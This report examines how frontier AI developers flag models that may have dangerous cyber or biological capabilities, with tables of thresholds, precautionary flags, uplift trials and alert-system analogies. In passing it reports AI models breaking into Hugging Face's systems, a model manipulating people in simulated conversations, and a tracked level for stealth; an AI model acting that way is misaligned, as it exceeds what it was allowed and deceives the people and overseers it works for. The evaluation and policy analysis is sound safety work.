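A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, welcomes the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* because they prompt action before a risk becomes severe. But the researcher points out that Google does not explain how significant harm from weapons differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth level. So Google's staff could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about which level it has reached.

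### OpenAI's two stages

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model within scope before release to decide which models need closer study. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that it needs a "deep dive". A deep dive can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, evaluations by outside organisations and laboratory studies. OpenAI introduced this process because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace.

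The earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, shows what a second stage can add.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 50 | 950 | – |
| Flagged by automated tests | 48 | 190 | 20% |
| Flagged again by experts | 45 | 19 | 70% |

The experts study 238 models instead of 1,000. Together, the two stages catch 90 percent of the dangerous models, as the single test did in the earlier example, but they raise 19 false alarms instead of 95. But the experts never see the two dangerous models that the automated tests missed, so a developer should set the indicative thresholds low and rely on the experts to rule out the false alarms.

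An indicative threshold concerns what a model can do now, while Google's alert thresholds also allow for progress before the next assessment. OpenAI instead starts work on safeguards before making a formal decision if a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. This would move some of the checking from release to training. OpenAI called these guidelines early and was still working on a framework to codify them.

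Stronger safeguards can require substantial computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Tornado watches and volcanic alert levels

American forecasters also have a stage before the tornado warning. A national centre issues a tornado watch for a large area, usually for four to eight hours, when conditions favour tornadoes. Local offices then issue warnings for much smaller areas, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. If forecasters are confident that several strong tornadoes will occur, they issue a "particularly dangerous situation" watch. If they expect severe thunderstorms but few or no tornadoes, they issue a severe thunderstorm watch.

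Krocak and Brooks (2021), in *The Influence of Weather Watch Type on the Quality of Tornado Warnings*, sorted tornadoes from the decade through 2017 by the watch in force at the time. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Watch in force | Tornadoes | Share of all tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,612 | 26% |
| Severe thunderstorm | 2,073 | 15% |
| Tornado | 6,839 | 49% |
| Particularly dangerous situation | 1,531 | 11% |

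About 60 percent of tornadoes occurred during either kind of tornado watch, and a quarter occurred with no watch of any kind. If local offices could issue warnings only during a tornado watch, they would miss at least 40 percent of tornadoes. But they can issue a warning at any time, even when no watch is in effect. AI developers should likewise let experts investigate a worrying model even if it scored below every indicative threshold.

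Forecasters warned of more tornadoes in advance, and gave more notice, when a more serious watch was in force. From 2008 to 2012, they warned in advance of 76 percent of tornadoes during ordinary tornado watches, but only 52 percent during severe thunderstorm watches. From 2013 to 2017, after forecasters had become more reluctant to warn, the figures were 65 and 42 percent. Average notice rose from 5.5 minutes outside any watch to 15.1 minutes during "particularly dangerous situation" watches. The false-alarm ratio was only slightly lower under the more serious watches.

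Krocak and Brooks caution that they can't tell whether the watches improved the warnings, because they can't separate the effect of a watch from that of the weather. A watch may make local forecasters more alert, or the storms that lead to a watch may be easier to recognise. The false-alarm ratio can't separate these explanations either. Forecasters who are more willing to warn during a watch will raise more false alarms, but tornadoes are also more common then, which makes each warning more likely to be right.

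Volcano observatories use alert levels that can last for months. The United States Geological Survey has four: normal, advisory, watch and warning. Scientists raise the level as unrest increases and lower it if the volcano calms down. A low level doesn't guarantee safety. Japan's Mount Ontake was at the lowest of its five levels when it erupted in September 2014 and left 63 people dead or missing. An AI model's abilities don't fade the way volcanic unrest does, so a developer should lower an alert only when it has better evidence about what the model can do.

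### Whether to add more levels

Biological weapons present the strongest case for more levels. Developers can't ethically test the whole process of making and releasing a pathogen, so their evidence is always partial. They need evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the capability threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single uncertain step. This biases even people acting in good faith towards finding that the threshold has not been crossed. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons but took protective measures anyway.

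One remedy is to keep the existing threshold and add lower ones based on results that developers can measure, such as how much faster novices finish a laboratory task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would decide in advance which safeguards each result requires. Partial evidence of danger would then be enough to trigger some safeguards, and a developer that chose not to add them would have to explain why.

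Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes a related proposal for dangerous capabilities in general in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). Developers would identify the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and order them by how close each one brings the model to unacceptable risk. They could then attach safeguards to these skills and report each skill as soon as it appears. Apollo Research also suggests that companies agree on a common list, so that they all interpret the same early sign in the same way.

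If a skill really is necessary, its absence rules out the danger. But experts can be wrong about what is necessary. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test for devising new biological threats but may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Attackers may also combine two models that each lack a different skill, so testing each model alone would give false reassurance about both.

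The main objection to adding levels is that each one creates another boundary to argue about. If a test scored out of 100 has a measurement error of 5 points either way, a single threshold at 80 leaves scores from 75 to 85, a tenth of the scale, open to dispute. Thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80 leave two-fifths of it open to dispute. The problem is worse if the levels are defined in words, as with Google's "significant" and "severe" harm, because better measurement won't settle the argument. Extra levels can also be useless. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they hadn't affected how it ran its safety work.

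More boundaries mean more disputes, but most of them should matter less. A developer has less reason to fight over a boundary at 40, which might decide whether it pays for a laboratory study, than over one at 80, which might decide whether it can release the product. With only one threshold, everything depends on a single decision, usually made when the model is nearly ready for sale. Intermediate levels are worth having for biological weapons, where direct proof will never be available, provided that each level depends on a measurable result and requires a specific action. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, because testers can observe much more of the dangerous ability directly.

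## Flagging a model because danger cannot be ruled out

Tests can leave a developer unsure whether a model is above or below one of a framework's levels, however many levels it has. An assessment can show that a model has a dangerous capability, rule it out, or do neither. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) contains a finding of each kind.

| Level | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
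| Cyberattack, Critical | Shown | Astra wrote working exploits for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system |
| Biological and chemical weapons, High | Neither | Astra beat OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but two of the three may have become too easy |
| Biological and chemical weapons, Critical | Ruled out | Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four current tests |

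OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, and says laboratory studies may lead it to change that classification. Several developers have flagged models on this basis since 2025, and most of their public warnings about dangerous capabilities began as precautionary flags.

### Ruling in and ruling out

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Testers can show that a model is over the threshold by establishing either ability, but to rule that out they must exclude both, whatever tools and prompts an attacker might try.

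A handful of failures excludes very little. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, included seven "Elite" challenges, and Astra solved none of them. A model that could solve 35 percent of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in twenty, since 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, failed all 13 of Google's newest hacking challenges, which by the same arithmetic leaves a success rate of up to 21 percent open. (Both figures assume that the challenges are independent and about equally hard.)

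For biological weapons, ruling danger out can be easier than ruling it in, since a single necessary step that the model can't help with may be enough. But the tests are mostly stand-ins for the steps of an attack. In OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level, a model has to predict, for instance, how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI calls its thresholds for these tests preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra scored well below most of the thresholds, but on one test it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

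### Who bears the burden of proof

A developer that flags a model whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability takes on the burden of proof, as the strong form of the precautionary principle requires. It must apply safeguards until it can show that the model lacks the capability. Without this rule, it could carry on as before until someone showed that the model had the capability. The developer can still set an easy standard of proof for itself.

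According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), if Google can't rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. It also adds a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threats.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes monitoring that applies the same principle on a much smaller scale. When the monitoring system detects that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

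The burden of proof can also affect how testers score a test. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and set the indicative threshold at 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused to answer many of the questions because of its safety training. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer. This score was 90 percent, and OpenAI treated the test as over the threshold. Excluding the refused questions would give about 86 percent, which is also over the threshold. A developer that required proof of danger could have reported only the 63 percent, which is below it.

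Reversing the burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from testing. A company that must act only on proven danger has a reason not to test thoroughly. If doubt is enough to require safeguards, the company has a reason to pay for good tests, because they may free it from safeguards it doesn't need. But it also has a reason to prefer tests that are easy to pass.

### The argument for precautionary flags

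The argument for treating doubt as a flag has three premises:

1. Tests tend to understate what a model can do.
2. Missing a dangerous capability costs far more than applying safeguards needlessly.
3. The developer can relax the safeguards later if the danger turns out to be absent.

It follows, on this argument, that a developer whose tests are inconclusive should act as if the model had the capability.

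Astra shows how tests can understate a model's ability. When OpenAI's experts had it try to break into a widely used browser, it took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

But tests can also overstate ability. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that it solved some of them from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Biology tests measure knowledge that is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. Google's testers found Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally accurate but not detailed enough for poorly equipped attackers to act on, and in the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with AI models did no better than novices with internet search. The premise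 is therefore much better supported for cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model carry out the attack, than for biology, where they infer ability from answers to questions.

The claim about costs is another application of the cost-loss rule. The usual objection is that needless safeguards impose a substantial burden. OpenAI warned that its protections for Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. In a hypothetical case, experts can't determine whether each of 30 models is dangerous, and the probabilities they assign average 15 percent. If the experts are calibrated, about four or five of the models are dangerous.

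| Cost of each flag | Cost of flagging all 30 | Cost of silence, at 100 per missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (extra monitoring) | 60 | 450 |
| 20 (a pause in development) | 600 | 450 |

Flagging is clearly worthwhile if it leads only to monitoring, even though about 25 of the 30 flags are wrong, but not if every flag stops development. The objection is therefore a reason not to apply the full set of safeguards to every doubtful case, but the argument for less burdensome safeguards still holds. A developer could monitor a model when the probability of danger is 2 percent and pause its training only at 20 percent.

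The weakest premise is that safeguards can be relaxed later. This is possible in principle, but the evidence to justify it may never arrive, and time lost to a pause cannot be recovered. Google kept its weapons safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro even after concluding that the model was below the alert threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological and chemical weapons in July 2025, and 14 months later it was still calling the rating precautionary. It ended its main training pauses in August 2026 because it had built stronger protections, not because it had ruled out the danger. Defenders of precautionary flags can reply that developers keep these safeguards because they are tolerable. That is plausible for filters that block questions about pathogens, which inconvenience few people, but much less plausible for a halt to training.

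Even with all three premises, the argument would justify flagging every capable model unless the developer says how much doubt is enough to warrant a flag. In its August statement on Astra, OpenAI gave neither a probability nor such a standard.

### The record since 2025

The earliest flag in the table below was for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reported that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter safeguards than it had used for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. Google followed in August with its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers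 a model that works on several ideas in parallel before it answers.

The most recent entry is Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in his newsletter, *thezvi*.

| Date | Developer and model | Finding as the developer put it | Evidence | Action | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out ASL-3 uplift for weapons | Trials with people, expert probing, virology tests | Release under ASL-3 safeguards | Unresolved |
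| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High for biological and chemical weapons | No definitive evidence that it could help novices cause severe harm | Biological safeguards | Unresolved; OpenAI still rated Astra High as a precaution in September 2026 |
| 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber alert threshold reached | Tests of hacking skill | Safeguards and more frequent tests | Critical level not met |
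| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | "More evaluation needed" on weapons | Detailed technical knowledge, help with some stages of an attack | Release with extra safeguards | Critical level not met |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High for cyberattack | No definitive evidence that it reached High | Cyber safeguards | Unresolved for this model; OpenAI rated a later one, GPT-5.6 Sol, High |
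| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical for cyberattack | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Stricter security; some work paused | OpenAI designated it Critical on 1 September |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | "Cannot rule out" that it is approaching critical levels for cyberattack and biological weapons | A large rise in capability over earlier Gemini models | New safeguards and monitoring of agents | None yet |

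Gemini 2.5 Pro is a slightly different case from the others, because Google said only that it had reached an alert threshold. Google reported the same for Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, according to an extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Argon is harder to classify. *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reported that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that no model had yet reached a critical level, and that Google would not launch a model that was reaching one without appropriate safeguards. By October, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, Google could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was "approaching" two critical levels, as well as the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. This wording is weaker than the designation Google had described a year earlier, because a model can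 approach a level without reaching it. Mowshowitz calls the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. An alert threshold already signals that a model may be near a critical level, so readers need to know whether Google is reporting an alert or a possible crossing.

Two more flags came in November 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. OpenAI also said its threshold had been met, so neither company raised its flag because it could not rule the capability out.

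### Deep Think: a flag that Google withdrew

Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that Google reported. Experts also asked it open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats, ranging from what a layperson might ask to what only an experienced specialist could answer. Its replies were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and some were precise enough to be useful in practice. Google concluded that the model gave real help with some stages of some attacks and had reached the alert threshold. Google wanted to study the model further before deciding whether it had reached the critical level.

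Google released the model on 1 August 2025 without waiting for that study. In response to the flag, it added measures to stop dangerous answers, monitored use for serious abuse, and limited or closed abusive accounts. It also tested whether people could get around these measures, and argued in an internal safety case that they dealt with the risks it had found. Google already protected the model's weights to the standard recommended in its framework for the critical level.

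In November Google reported that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google gave no date or method for the analysis alongside that statement. It had also kept the details of its threat scenarios secret to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but makes the clearance hard for outsiders to check. They can say only that Google, which issued the flag, later judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

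This was still a fairly good use of a precautionary flag. Google acted while it was unsure, kept the product on sale and continued to study the question. If the final analysis was right, the downside was a few months of safeguards that Deep Think didn't strictly need.

### Astra: a provisional flag made firm

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of strong results, and published it the next day without scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted at the time that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical.

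OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights and began monitoring all its work as an agent. Work that didn't meet the new requirements stopped, and a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August. It is hard to say how much of this disruption came from the flag. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the flag and a break-in in July, when other OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two-week pause in training followed the break-in, and the requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools followed the flag.

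By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence. Because Astra might have memorised the flaws in ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

The most important evidence came from experts who had Astra attack real software without hints. According to the system card, they supervised only for safety and to check the results, and Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. When asked to adapt the attack to the official release, Astra succeeded after 12 more hours. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

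The outside evidence was more mixed. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, since Irregular tested without internet access while OpenAI's experts allowed it, and the two may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". The difference does show that even the firm finding needed judgement. So does the threshold's requirement of exploits in "many" hardened systems, because the expert tests that OpenAI described in detail covered one browser and one operating system.

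The provisional flag had led OpenAI to do much of the work on safeguards before the finding was firm. On 1 September OpenAI also announced that it considered those safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released Astra, restricting the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for proof before starting work on the safeguards, it would have had to release Astra later or with less protection.

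### New evidence or a new definition

OpenAI's definition of Critical was the same on 7 August and 1 September, so the change in Astra's status must have come from new evidence or a new reading of the old evidence. Google's case is less clear because Google revised its framework in September 2025, between the Deep Think flag and the Gemini 3 Pro report, and used a new definition of its critical level for weapons.

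| | Definition in August 2025 | Definition in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A low-resourced actor | Low to medium resourced actors |
| Kind of help | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
| Result | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

("Dual-use" protocols are laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses.) The new definition is broader in that it includes attackers with more resources. But it is also based on the increase in expected harm rather than the increase in someone's ability. Expected harm depends on how likely people are to attempt an attack and succeed, so a model could make an attacker considerably more able and still add little expected harm if hardly anyone would try.

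Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons under the old rules, while Gemini 3 Pro did not under the new ones. But Google found that Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on the LAB-Bench biology tests, with a notable gain on cloning questions, and no differently on virology troubleshooting. It would be surprising if a model with those scores had fallen below the old threshold, so the revision probably explains at least part of the difference.

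New evidence may explain the rest. Google had experts compare Gemini 3 Pro's help with what an attacker could find on the web, and they found that the model mainly saved time. Google also had early results from a laboratory trial, though the trial used an older Gemini model. These tests address real-world harm more directly than multiple-choice questions do.

Google could have separated the two explanations by reporting four results instead of two.

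| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think | Alert threshold reached | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | Alert threshold not reached |

If Deep Think had also fallen below the new alert threshold, the change would be due to the new definition, whereas it would be due to the evidence if Gemini 3 Pro had fallen below the old threshold. Any developer that revises a threshold could assess its latest model under both versions, which would usually take little extra work because the developer has already run the tests.

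Google has a good argument for the revision. It says the new method assesses the harm that models may cause in the real world instead of looking mainly at capability in isolation, and harm is what people ultimately care about. But Google also calls its estimates of expected harm "highly uncertain" because historical data is lacking. This problem led Koessler and colleagues to recommend capability thresholds over direct limits on risk. The new definition may describe the danger better, but it leaves more room for judgement about whether a model meets it.

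Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold after the revision. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original set, compared with 4 for Deep Think. Google judged the model to be below the critical level and introduced a harder set of challenges, none of which the model solved. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, and OpenAI likewise retired two hacking tests for that reason. But a new test can change which models a developer flags even when the written definition stays the same.

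Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and weighs the results together, work if the company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if its leaders only want to look careful. He thinks the practical decisions of the three main companies have seemed reasonable so far.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Some flags stay provisional because no available test can settle them. Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" when it introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory study, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more capable models had appeared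 by the time it was finished.

A model may enter this zone long before it is dangerous and never clearly leave it. Suppose that quick tests stop being informative once a model reaches 40 on a scale of ability, that the danger begins at 80, and that models gain 20 points a year. Developers would spend two years unable to tell whether their models were dangerous. If a laboratory study takes a year, the newest model would be 20 points ahead of the one studied by the time the study ended. Finding that a model at 50 was safe would be little evidence that its successor at 70 was safe too.

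Anthropic applied the relevant safeguards despite the uncertainty, but it pointed out that a company's private doubts are a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act. The usual argument for precaution leaves out this drawback. Competitors and governments can reasonably ask for proof, and a company that can neither confirm nor rule out the danger has none. A precautionary flag can therefore justify the developer's own safeguards while persuading hardly anyone else.

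Anthropic also keeps two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Having two levels lets the company rule out one while remaining unsure about the other. With a single level, "we cannot rule out biological risk" could refer to a novice who copies a known pathogen or an expert team that designs a new one. Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2, which suggests that it still had some doubt about that judgment.

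### What the flags reveal about error rates

The table contains six precautionary flags, excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro, which only reached an alert threshold. OpenAI later confirmed its flag on Astra, and Google withdrew its flag on Deep Think. One wrong flag out of two gives a false-alarm ratio of 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 99 percent. If the other four flags are also resolved, the ratio for all six will be between one in six and five in six.

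The table lists only models that developers flagged, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Both verdicts came from the companies that had issued the flags, and Google reached its verdict either after it changed the definition or shortly before.

The verdict on Deep Think also doesn't show that Google was wrong to flag it. Google said only that it couldn't yet tell whether the model had reached the critical level. If it privately put the probability at 20 percent, it should expect four out of five models flagged this way to fall short of that level. None of the six public statements included a probability, so nobody can check whether these developers were well calibrated or would have flagged any capable model.

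## What would show that a flag was right or wrong

To check a developer's flags, someone would have to find out which of the flagged models were dangerous, even if every flag came with a probability. The absence of an attack doesn't show that a warning was wrong, as the absence of a storm would, because safeguards may have prevented the attack.

Severe attacks are also rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even if the model has no safeguards. Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has such an ability, and that an unprotected model with the ability has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to a severe attack. With these invented numbers, one year without an attack lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 30 percent to 29.8 percent. Halving the odds would take 69 such years. The table adds a more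 common kind of attack, and safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten.

| Yearly chance of an attack if the model is dangerous and unprotected | Probability of danger after a quiet year without safeguards | Probability of danger after a quiet year with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.8% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 28.9% |

A year without attacks is good evidence that an unprotected model is harmless if a dangerous model would lead to frequent attacks. It is almost no evidence that a model with safeguards is harmless, because the safeguards may have prevented the attacks. When attacks would be rare anyway, a year without them is weak evidence with or without safeguards.

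An attack wouldn't settle the question either. The attacker may have asked the model for something a search engine would have supplied, so investigators would have to work out what the model contributed.

### Four events to score a flag against

Evaluators can judge a flag before any harm occurs by whether the model scores higher on a test, succeeds at a realistic task, or measurably improves people's performance. They can also judge it by real-world harm. In a hypothetical example, a developer warns that a model may help novices make a dangerous virus, and evaluators later collect these results.

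| Event | Standard for a hit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher test score | 60% on questions about laboratory problems | 72% | Hit |
| Success at a realistic task | A correct plan for a harmless procedure in half of attempts | 11 of 20 attempts | Hit |
| Measured uplift | Twice as many novices finish the procedure | 12% of 1,000 novices with the model, 10% of 1,000 without | False alarm |
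| Real-world harm | An attack that depended on the model | No attack, with safeguards in place | Unknown |

The developer and a critic can disagree about whether the flag was right and both have their facts right, because the developer defends it with the test score and the critic attacks it with the uplift.

The fairest way to judge a flag is against the event that its capability threshold describes. Anthropic's flag on Claude Opus 4 concerned help for people with basic technical training, so evaluators should score it by uplift, meaning how much the model improves what those people can do. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack describes what a model can do without human help, so realistic tasks are the better measure. Google's current critical level for weapons requires additional expected harm, which nobody can observe, so any verdict on a flag at that level will rest partly on an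 estimate. Developers could avoid much of the later argument over a flag by naming the event, the standard and a date when they issue it.

Google's tests for manipulation show that one of these events can happen without another. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also ran a study with 610 people, some of whom talked to a model while others read flashcards with common arguments. On most measures, both models changed people's beliefs or behaviour more than the flashcards did, but Google found no significant difference between the two models' effects.

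The connection between uplift and harm is also weak. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without. They thus expected a fivefold uplift to only about double the risk. These forecasts are opinion, but they imply that a flag could be right about uplift and many years could still pass without such an outbreak.

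### The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

The trial whose results those forecasters were trying to predict is the largest study of uplift in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks to work on the virus-reconstruction tasks, without technical instruction. The trial measured what the models could contribute without safety filters, as a capability threshold requires. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

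| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these three differences was statistically significant. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

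These results neither confirm nor refute the biological flags of 2025. On a ratio scale, the estimated uplift of 1.42 is about halfway between no effect and a doubling, so it favours neither, but it does make a tripling unlikely. A developer could therefore count the trial as evidence against its flag if it had defined "significant" help as a tripling of success at such tasks, but not if it had defined it as a doubling.

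The main comparison, between 4 people and 5, is even weaker. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial also didn't test any one developer's flag. Participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the result can't be attributed to Claude Opus 4 or any other single model. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they simplified some of the tasks. An attacker would have to manage without that help, but might also work for longer than eight weeks and use the models more skilfully. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case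 estimate.

When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early laboratory results from this same trial. Google attributes those results to Panoplia Laboratories. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, identifies this as the former name of Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. Google's judgement and the published trial are therefore not independent evidence about 2025 models.

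### When the model's advice was wrong

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents evidence against one reading of the trial, that novices lack the hands-on skill for laboratory work and no chatbot can supply it. If that reading is right, the flags were probably premature and will stay so for some time. The evidence comes from the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models during a task in which they had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, and a way to join them, before starting the laboratory work.

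The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having asked for the right pieces, but many had also asked for several others and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 finished the task. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

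If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This figure is optimistic because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But the internet group finished this task slightly more often than the group with models, so good advice might have turned a small disadvantage into a substantial uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to newer models, although only another trial can show how much more they help.

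Another trial would take time. A member of the trial team writes in METR's account that a team of four worked on this one for more than a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading set of biology questions. The team member proposes a new trial about every six months, with developers relying on quicker tests in between. This schedule would be acceptable only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards on a model after release, which it can't do once other people have copies of the model's weights.

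### Why cyber flags are easier to check

If a model finds a flaw in real software, the software's maker can confirm it within days, and the result doesn't depend on how well a novice follows instructions. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google said it had used Argon to find a flaw in a software package used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and Google said that other frontier models had missed it. If the comparison was fair, Argon added something attackers couldn't already get from other models, but one flaw is far from proof that a model has reached a critical level.

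A model may also manage the separate steps of an attack without being able to carry out the whole. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, which each tested a single step, such as exploiting a known flaw. It solved none of the 13 newer ones, which simulated complete attacks with several stages. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model fails all of 10 attempts, its success rate per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it fails all of 200, the upper limit is 1.5 percent. Anyone who cites such failures as proof of a false alarm should therefore give the number of attempts.

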